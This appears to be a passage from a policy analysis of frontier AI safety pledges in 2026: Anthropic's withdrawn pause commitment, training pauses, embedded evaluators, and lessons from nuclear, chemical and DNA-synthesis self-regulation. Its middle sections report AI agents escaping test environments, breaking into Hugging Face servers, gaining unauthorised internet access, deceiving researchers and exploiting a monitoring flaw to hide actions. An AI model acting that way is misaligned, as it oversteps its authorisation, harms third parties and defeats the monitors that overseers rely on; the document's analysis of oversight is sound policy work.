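Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to favour it cautiously. In their view, Anthropic had three options once it could not meet its own standard: pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, or drop the pledge openly. They prefer the last because using the escape clause would have rewarded the company for understating the danger. They also think that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for laws to solve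 it, and that Anthropic has done less of this than its own argument implies it should.

### Why critics call it a broken promise

Mowshowitz wrote on 1 April 2026 that it was better for Anthropic to withdraw the pledge early than to break it when it applied. He did not argue that the company should have paused merely because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, went further and called the old policy unworkable. Both complained that Anthropic had benefited from people believing the pledge and should accept the consequences of withdrawing it. The two sides therefore disagree less about the decision than about what the company owed people who had relied on the pledge.

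Good evidence shows that people relied on the pledge. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the sentence in bold type on the second page. After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had meant only that the conditions were clear at the time, not that they would never change.

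Drake Thomas, another employee, defended version 3.0 but conceded much of this. He said that the first version's text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, that this showed poor judgement, and that the policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about safety. Because he supports the change, his admission is stronger evidence than a critic's memory. The text was less deceptive than the conversations seem to have been, since it always allowed the board to amend the policy. From October 2024 onwards, readers could also find the competitor clause, although Mowshowitz fairly observes that it read like an emergency provision, not a condition on the whole policy.

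The timing is harder to defend. According to Thomas, from January 2025 staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0. Two months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Companies discuss many changes they never make, and Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved this one only shortly before its release. Still, for about a year outsiders were judging Anthropic by a promise that its staff knew might be dropped.

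Strictly, the pledge had not begun to bind when Anthropic dropped it, because the company had not announced crossing a threshold whose requirements it could not meet. But the pledge was becoming more expensive even though its wording had not changed. If better models raise the chance of a pause from one in twenty, as in the first section's example, to one in two, the expected cost of the pledge rises tenfold. A company that looks ahead will want to drop the pledge before it has to pause, so the lack of a formal breach is little evidence of whether Anthropic would have paused.

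Mowshowitz quotes a broader claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies. Yudkowsky said that, as far as he could recall, they had gone back on every promise to later do something expensive for safety, apart from one decision by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The ASL-3 protections are a counterexample, though they cost fairly little compared with a halt in training. Mowshowitz proposed a better test. If Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost, he would say publicly that he had been wrong to expect it to go ahead regardless.

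The prediction that later pledges will lose credibility is difficult to check because some of the people who say they have lost trust had little to begin with. Yudkowsky says he never believed in the policy. Anthropic has since met some of its new goals. By 2 April 2026, it had launched the security research projects on its Roadmap and finished an internal report on data retention. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. These steps show that the company is following its new policy, but none required it to accept much of a competitive disadvantage.

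Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI's competitor clause came ten months earlier, so version 3.0 cannot have caused it. The revisions by Google DeepMind and Meta in April 2026 were milder than most in Zhu's counts. Some of the retreats from pause promises that the Future of Life Institute reported in July also predated version 3.0.

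### Was competition the cause?

Competition was only one of the pressures on the pledge. Chris Painter of METR said that Anthropic had been forced into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Karnofsky stressed that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026. These conditions all worsened over the same period, so one decision by one company cannot show how much each contributed. Each would, however, have led to a different replacement for the pledge.

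Scientific uncertainty alone does not explain why Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop. The company could have given up its fixed levels and lists of safeguards but kept the promise, using a standard it wrote that a developer can meet with a strong argument for safety, without an exact threshold set years in advance. Instead, Anthropic made its duty to delay under that standard depend on where its rivals stood. Uncertainty probably made competition matter more, because a company that cannot tell whether a danger is real will be less willing to fall behind its rivals to avoid it.

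The lack of regulation is closely tied to competition, since a law that stopped everyone would remove the disadvantage of stopping. It could also have mattered apart from competition, if Anthropic had wanted a public authority to decide when a risk was too high. In that case, the company would probably have promised to obey an independent body's verdict whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, but it gives Anthropic's own outside reviewers only the power to comment.

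Political events in early 2026 cannot have started the change, because staff had seen drafts for at least three months and had known of the idea for a year. A gradual loss of hope in government action fits the dates better. That loss of hope would also have made competition harder to escape, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on competition.

Commercial interest is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A company with no rivals would also lose revenue by pausing, and might withdraw its pledge for that reason alone. Anthropic still promises to delay when it is far ahead, which a company concerned only with revenue would have little reason to do. But Anthropic gives up little by promising this if it doesn't expect to be far ahead, and a company that simply wanted more freedom would probably blame its competitors too.

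No frontier developer has faced the same science and politics with little competition, so a fair comparison isn't possible. Anthropic's behavior when competitive pressure eases may be more revealing. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors. If a law or strong evidence about rivals' safeguards removed the disadvantage of pausing, and Anthropic still refused to delay a highly capable model that it could not show to be safe, that would suggest competition was mostly an excuse for withdrawing the pledge.

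## Pauses, withheld models and outside evaluators in 2026

About six months after Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, it and OpenAI each paused some of their training, although neither was carrying out a promise. During tests at both companies, AI agents (models that do tasks by operating software themselves) had got into other organisations' systems without permission.

### Pauses that followed accidents

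In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to 24ur's *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It delayed a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks, until 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold after that.

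OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra, its next flagship model, because of its cyberattack capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested on 7 August that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing a release for this reason. OpenAI released Astra in September.

Anthropic's pauses followed three incidents that it disclosed in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists some high-risk environments that were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitoring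 system. The company later lifted the pause on outside evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access, and resumed training on 1 October. The exercise uncovered a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites rely on, so other organisations benefited from this pause as well.

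OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

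Meta also delayed a Muse model. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had attributed the delay to safety and security concerns while implying that the industry did not need to slow down.

| Step | Trigger | Length | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some frontier training | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, and until 28 August for a large run | Over, except for some small runs |
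| OpenAI slows Astra | Possible use in cyberattacks | From 7 August until September | Over |
| Anthropic suspends risky training environments | Three incidents disclosed in July | Several weeks | Mostly over |
| Anthropic stops outside cyber evaluations | The same incidents | At least until 31 August | Over |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A model gains internet access | From September until 1 October | Over |
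| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeds its authorisation | Nearly two months until a successor | Successor on sale |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | Security not yet satisfactory | At least six weeks from 30 November | Under way |

The losses from pausing work or withholding a model are hard to establish. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in its August overhaul, and Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but the estimate covers only the computing power used to investigate the break-in. Lost time probably matters more. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, two weeks is about 15% of the lead. The loss is smaller if staff and computers keep working on something useful, and at OpenAI smaller training runs, other research and customer products all continued. Withholding GPT-6.1 cost OpenAI the extra sales the upgrade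 would have brought, while the existing Astra stayed on the market.

According to Gizmodo, Anthropic started moving staff, including around 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy in early April. The July incidents cannot have caused the move, because it began before them, around the time Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the same summer, but each was responding to its own accident, so the overlap is weak evidence that either copied the other. They also had little chance to respond to each other, because OpenAI described its two-week pause on 18 August, after smaller-scale training had resumed, and Anthropic described its own on 31 August, when most of the affected training was running again. In an assurance game, a pause that a rival company hears about only afterwards cannot persuade that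 company to pause at the same time, though it might make the company more trusting next time.

These episodes show that a frontier developer will stop for weeks when its own systems have caused harm and it can see what to repair. They are weaker evidence on whether it would give up a model that worked and sold well but might be dangerous. Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would have reason to fix agents that break into other companies' servers, since the victims can sue, and models that lie about their work, since customers do not want them. The pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November is a harder test because it holds back a future model.

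### A pledge made and matched on the same day

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in the developers, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, the only one it could carry out alone. Evaluators would have "employee-like access" to check whether a company was following its own safety practices and commitments. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

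Access matters because most outside testing has taken place just before release, through the same kind of interface that customers use. Evaluators testing this way cannot see how a model behaved during training or how the developer uses it internally. Nine days after the pledges, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalating serious findings. It recommended that assessors cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the models' alignment (whether they do what their developers intend).

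The companies then had to negotiate terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Reuters published its story a few days later, so bad publicity from it cannot explain the change, although Anthropic may have known that reporters were asking questions.

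### What the two companies delivered

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to its internal systems (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. OpenAI announced its agreements a month later. The one with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has the most detailed public terms.

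| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Relevant code, training data and intermediate models, for agreed models and periods |
| Staff | General encouragement to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Anthropic compares it to the permanent inspectors in large banks | Four months |
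| Questions | METR's own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions |
| Publication | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Independent conclusions in two reports, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it some protection. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently,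 though Apollo can say if OpenAI declines to confirm it. An employee's warning about something that left no written trace could therefore stay out of the report, and readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

OpenAI's other three agreements differ a good deal. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can choose what to investigate within it. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, was still under discussion. Transluce, another research group, will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are adequate. It also plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). That study would be the most relevant to a pause pledge, which raises the question of how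 the company responds to bad results.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and their main audience is OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

Critics focused on whether the evaluators could talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, but he was its technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so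 he knows how such access works in practice.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work, said that they would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. That is a reasonable defence of a focused audit, since the records of a training run are more useful than wide access to the company for checking whether that run rewarded deception. But a focused audit can miss problems that nobody thought to include, which wide access was supposed to help evaluators find.

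The new terms fall short of what Altman promised in September, but they improve on OpenAI's earlier practice. From 21 July to 11 August, before either chief executive made a pledge, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. Both had escorts on site, and they could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted from their published summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They still found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

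Anthropic has come closer to fulfilling its pledge, but so far only with METR. The biosecurity group SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic had named as its first embedded evaluator, was still at an early stage in October. METR's team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. It will not be clear whether Anthropic keeps its promise in the strict sense until the arrangement becomes costly, when METR wants to publish something that embarrasses the company.

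An evaluator that can publish freely may still hold back. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Contract terms about editing don't remove that pressure, because developers choose their evaluators and can decline to work with them again.

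METR now has agreements with both companies, so comparable reports on each could provide the mutual inspection needed in the race models. Reuters reports that one precaution under discussion to prevent leaks would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations, it would protect trade secrets but prevent such comparisons.

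### What Google, Meta and xAI have done

Google and Meta had let outsiders examine unreleased models well before September. Both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the exercise that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company shared its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the public version could include only the non-public information that the companies approved. METR had considerable access for a limited time, but it did not have an embedded team that was free to publish.

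Google has since piloted a different approach. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a secure computing environment in which an outside tester runs a confidential test on a confidential model. The developer cannot see the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them, and the tester cannot copy the model. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*), a small model well behind the frontier. The method could remove one of the developers' main objections to outside testing, but it does not show how a company behaves internally.

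On 30 September, Google restricted initial access to its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, and said that the US government would get it before the general public. It also published a 217-page safety report. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, praised the report's length but complained that Google had picked its comparisons so that the new model always came out ahead. Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos Preview in a similar way, and Google may have been following Anthropic or responding to the same worry about cyberattacks.

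The public evidence on xAI is thinner. The company has given METR access for some of its work. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, proposed in September that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. Each developer would also have to give its unreleased model to the companies most able to copy it.

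### The accord, the standards body and antitrust law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, extended the pledge of independent evaluation from two companies to six. President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI presented its November programme as supporting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz points out that the announcement left out Altman's earlier pledge. The narrower programme may well satisfy the accord. A vague collective promise can make it easier for a company to retreat from a specific promise of its own, because the company can truthfully say it is doing what everyone agreed to.

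Evaluators have set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. The conditions include broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation, but they cannot be enforced unless evaluators are willing to refuse work that does not meet them. Refusing would be difficult for any of them, because few organisations are qualified and the public has a strong interest in having an evaluator inside these companies.

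Before the September pledges, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also begun discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight and can fine or expel its members. Such a body could set a common standard, so that no company would have to choose its own evaluators or negotiate terms with them. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's conduct without other tools, such as a requirement that the company fix the faults they find.

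American antitrust law makes it risky for AI developers to agree to hold back. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering their reasons. An agreement to train more slowly or release models later could look like such a deal, and a safety motive may not protect it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

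Companies face much less legal risk when they act separately. A developer may pause alone, and a rival may independently do the same. Sharing test methods or accident reports is also fairly safe, as long as companies don't use it to coordinate prices or release dates. Of the proposals in Amodei's essay, embedded evaluators therefore carry the least legal risk and coordination on pace carries the most. This may partly explain why the companies have made progress on evaluators but hardly any on pace.

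A 2026 bill would exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law, but its effect would depend on what counts as safety cooperation. An exemption for sharing information would mostly protect what companies can already do with careful legal advice. An exemption for agreed delays would remove the real obstacle, but it could also protect companies that want to keep selling old models at high prices. Requiring a public authority to approve each agreement and set an end date would reduce that danger. In the price experiments, conversation helped sellers cooperate most in medium-sized groups, which is encouraging for safety but is also why competition authorities worry about such conversation.

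### Why the companies matched each other

OpenAI and Anthropic most likely paused because the accidents frightened them. They stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong, fixed the specific weaknesses, and said little in public until they had restarted most of the work. A company acting mainly for show would have announced its pause at the start. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, which gave it a reason to distrust its other checks.

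Fear explains the September pledges less well. The Hugging Face break-in was two months old by then, and Altman matched Amodei's commitment within hours, too soon to have learned anything new about the danger. He might have been willing all along and waiting for a rival to move, as a player in an assurance game would be. But Anthropic then delivered first, on generous terms, and OpenAI followed a month later with narrower ones. If OpenAI had mainly feared being the only company to give outsiders access, Anthropic's example should have been enough for it to offer similar terms. Other concerns must have mattered more, perhaps leaks, or lawsuits that made internal conversations legally sensitive.

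Regulation was certainly a threat. Three days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal to require embedded evaluators. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to support a mandate, though it might do so to influence the details or to bind its rivals. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state called a loss of control in 80 incidents. ITPro presents the evaluator agreements as a response to political pressure. The lawsuit cannot have prompted them, because negotiations were under way in early October, but it may have affected when OpenAI announced them. The clearest evidence of developers' motives would come if the federal bill failed and the state cases ended, because developers would then cut back programmes meant to head off regulation and keep those they found useful.

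Share offerings gave both companies another reason to look responsible. In mid-November, Anthropic was days from its expected stock market debut, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after postponing its listing until 2027. If Anthropic's debut went ahead on schedule, its November delay came after the first investors had bought shares. A company that only wanted a good reputation for the sale would have had less reason to slow down by then, though managers still care about the share price afterwards. OpenAI's motive is still unclear, but if it widens its evaluators' access before listing and narrows it afterwards, reputation was probably the main one.

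Critics also allege that safety rules favour incumbents. An evaluation programme that costs a giant company almost nothing could be a serious burden for a newcomer, and an agreed slowdown would protect whoever is ahead when it begins. This motive could explain support for a standards body, but not the training pauses, which held back only the companies that made them. The rules that companies lobby for would help show their motive. Developers worried about danger should accept rules that apply only to the most capable models and be willing to let outsiders run the body, while those worried about newcomers would prefer expensive requirements for everyone and board seats for themselves.

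A company may have several of these motives at once, for example pausing out of fear and publicising the pause for its reputation. Its redactions may be the most revealing evidence of its motives. If Anthropic and OpenAI mainly want to protect trade secrets, their redactions should cover technical details whether a finding is good or bad for them, but if they mostly redact bad findings, they are protecting their reputations. Outsiders should be able to compare the redactions at least roughly once the reports appear, because METR can say publicly when it thinks an Anthropic redaction is unjustified, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions limit its conclusions.

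## Voluntary safety in other industries with few firms or shared reputations

METR's team started work inside Anthropic only in October 2026, so it is too early to know whether embedded evaluation will last. Nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and companies that make DNA to order set up voluntary safety programmes much earlier, and there is some evidence about which programmes changed firms' behaviour.

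### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect every plant. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), each utility had previously behaved like an "island unto itself", and they united because badly run plants threatened all the others.

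In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. INPO then covered 26 utilities with 104 reactors and inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other utilities just for that inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site, and ended with a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

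The public never sees these grades, but once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives of the rival utilities in a private room and tells them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot.

INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor, not counting the repairs that inspectors ask for. The utilities' mutual insurer charges higher premiums to plants with lower grades. It also requires a utility that leaves INPO to show that it has equivalent oversight, and none has ever tried. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always been a member.

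Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant shows what happened when a member did not respond. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter on the company's behalf to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO's inspectors reported declining performance in December 1984 and gave the plant a rating of 5 a year later. The National Commission writes that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for another 15 months. The NRC ordered it to shut down on 31 March 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

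The National Commission credits INPO's warnings with prompting that order. Pate doesn't make this claim in his own chronology, and he notes that the NRC had also criticised the plant's management in a June 1986 report. INPO had a clearer effect on what came next. Pate told a committee of the board that the recovery plan left the problems at head office untouched. The company resisted showing INPO its internal investigation, but Pate insisted, and the files described worse misconduct than managers had reported. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The company's president resigned about three weeks after Pate's letter, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Peer inspection found the problem early and helped to remove the people responsible, but a regulator had to stop the reactors.

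The industry's record since then is good. The National Commission reports fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in its measure of radiation accidents since the 1980s. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the 95 operating reactors in its top category. INPO's contribution to this record is uncertain. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC and insurers also inspected the same plants. Utilities had a commercial reason to improve too, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has at times criticised INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial.

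### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry also acted after a disaster damaged every firm's reputation. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the main trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members adopted more than 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets and graded their own progress. The programme had few costs and no means of enforcement, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

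King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. King and Lenox used the government's record of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and these were large firms that owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size making similar products, and measured how that gap changed from year to year.

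The average member improved by 0.045 less each year than a comparable non-member, on a scale where firms typically differed by about 0.8. For individual plants, the gap was 0.021. Chance alone would rarely produce such differences.

King and Lenox also compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between members and non-members. The result was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. This test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members down is therefore doubtful, but there is no sign that it sped them up.

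A second comparison covered total emissions before and after the programme began. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. In the plant-level version, the figures are 13 and 6. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start and left them with fewer easy improvements to make.

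Firms with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox describe how a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless firms look alike, which is the pooling outcome of the signalling models. Anyone could look up a plant's emissions, but King and Lenox needed several databases and considerable statistical analysis to judge whether a firm was doing well. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and it offered help to the slowest members.

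The programme later became stricter, at least on paper. The association was moving towards outside verification when King and Lenox wrote, and by 2011 its successor could expel firms that did not comply. The National Commission cites an analysis that attributes the programme's success mainly to executives of leading firms, who pressed laggards at industry meetings to improve. That is hard to reconcile with the figures up to 1996, because the association was already holding thousands of meetings a year by then. The figures end before outside verification began, so they cannot show whether it helped.

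### DNA companies that screen their orders

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, and a skilled customer could use it to rebuild a dangerous virus. In 2006, a reporter from *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. In 2009, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to check every order against a database of regulated pathogens and to check who is ordering.

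In ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the consortium's founders said they had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The consortium has since recruited more members, but IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* still puts its share of the industry at roughly 80%. These estimates are rough and may not measure quite the same thing, but they are no evidence that the uncovered part of the market has shrunk.

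NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes non-members never screen. But it also understates the risk, because someone planning an attack can choose the supplier. If even one capable company doesn't screen, screening by all the others may only delay the attacker a little.

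Non-members also put price pressure on members. NTI notes that the cost of screening an order is largely fixed while the price of DNA keeps falling. If a check costs $5, it adds 1% to a $500 order but 10% to a $50 order, and a company that skips it can charge less. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out that several free screening tools now exist, although someone still has to investigate suspicious orders. AEI also reports that many companies in the industry want screening to be mandatory. A company that already screens would benefit from such a law because its cheaper rivals would have to pay for screening too.

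Outsiders can check a supplier by placing a test order, as the reporter did, but otherwise they mostly have to trust what it says. The consortium requires members to follow its protocol, and GENEWIZ's *Gene Synthesis Services* advertises the company as a "screening-verified" member. But a company that dislikes the rules can stay out and keep selling. The arrangement has lasted since 2009, though its requirements are much less demanding than a pause would be for an AI developer.

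### Which conditions matter, and whether AI has them

| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care, to 1996 | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 26 in 2011, the whole industry | Up to 160 of about 1,500 | Five at first, now about 80% of the market |
| Cost to members | Inspections, repairs and higher premiums for bad grades | Low, with targets they set themselves | A check on every order |
| Who can see shirking | Rival chief executives, the insurer and sometimes the regulator | Anyone able to analyse emissions data | Anyone who places a test order |
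| What a shirker faces | Peer pressure, costlier insurance and possible loss of membership | Offers of help | Little, if it stays outside |
| Result | Lasted, while safety improved | Lasted, but members cut pollution no faster | Lasted, with a persistent gap in coverage |

All three programmes began after an event that embarrassed a whole industry. Shared damage therefore seems to get programmes started, but it can't explain why some work better than others. King and Lenox point out that the chemical firms shared a reputation, which an association can protect by improving public opinion instead of the plants. Nuclear utilities shared more than a reputation. The blogger Devanney argues that federal law had in effect made them insure each other against accidents.

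Frontier developers share some of the damage from an accident. A law passed after one company's failure would bind them all, and a catastrophe could ruin them all. But lesser accidents can help a rival. A business that stopped trusting OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in could move its work to Anthropic or Google, whereas a household that stopped trusting its utility usually could not switch to another.

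**Inspection by people who understand the work** separates INPO from Responsible Care more clearly. INPO also told every chief executive, in a private meeting, how the others were doing, which is the kind of mutual inspection that the race models require. The AI evaluators' agreements provide for a public report, but they don't give rivals a regular, comparable grade for each company. Developers could copy INPO's meeting by privately sharing grades for security and internal monitoring, without revealing how their models work.

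Borrowing inspectors from rivals would be harder for AI developers. American nuclear plants use a small number of known designs, so a visiting engineer learns few secrets. The National Commission expected trade secrets to be an obstacle even in oil drilling. In AI, a new training method may be worth more than anything else a company owns. Outside groups like METR avoid part of this problem.

METR's small size may be less of a weakness than its critics suggest. INPO's main inspections took about 150 person-weeks a year for the average utility, even assuming that all 20 members of a team worked for six full weeks. Six people working full-time at Anthropic would provide nearly twice that. But they would be inspecting a constantly changing technology, without INPO's decades of agreed standards.

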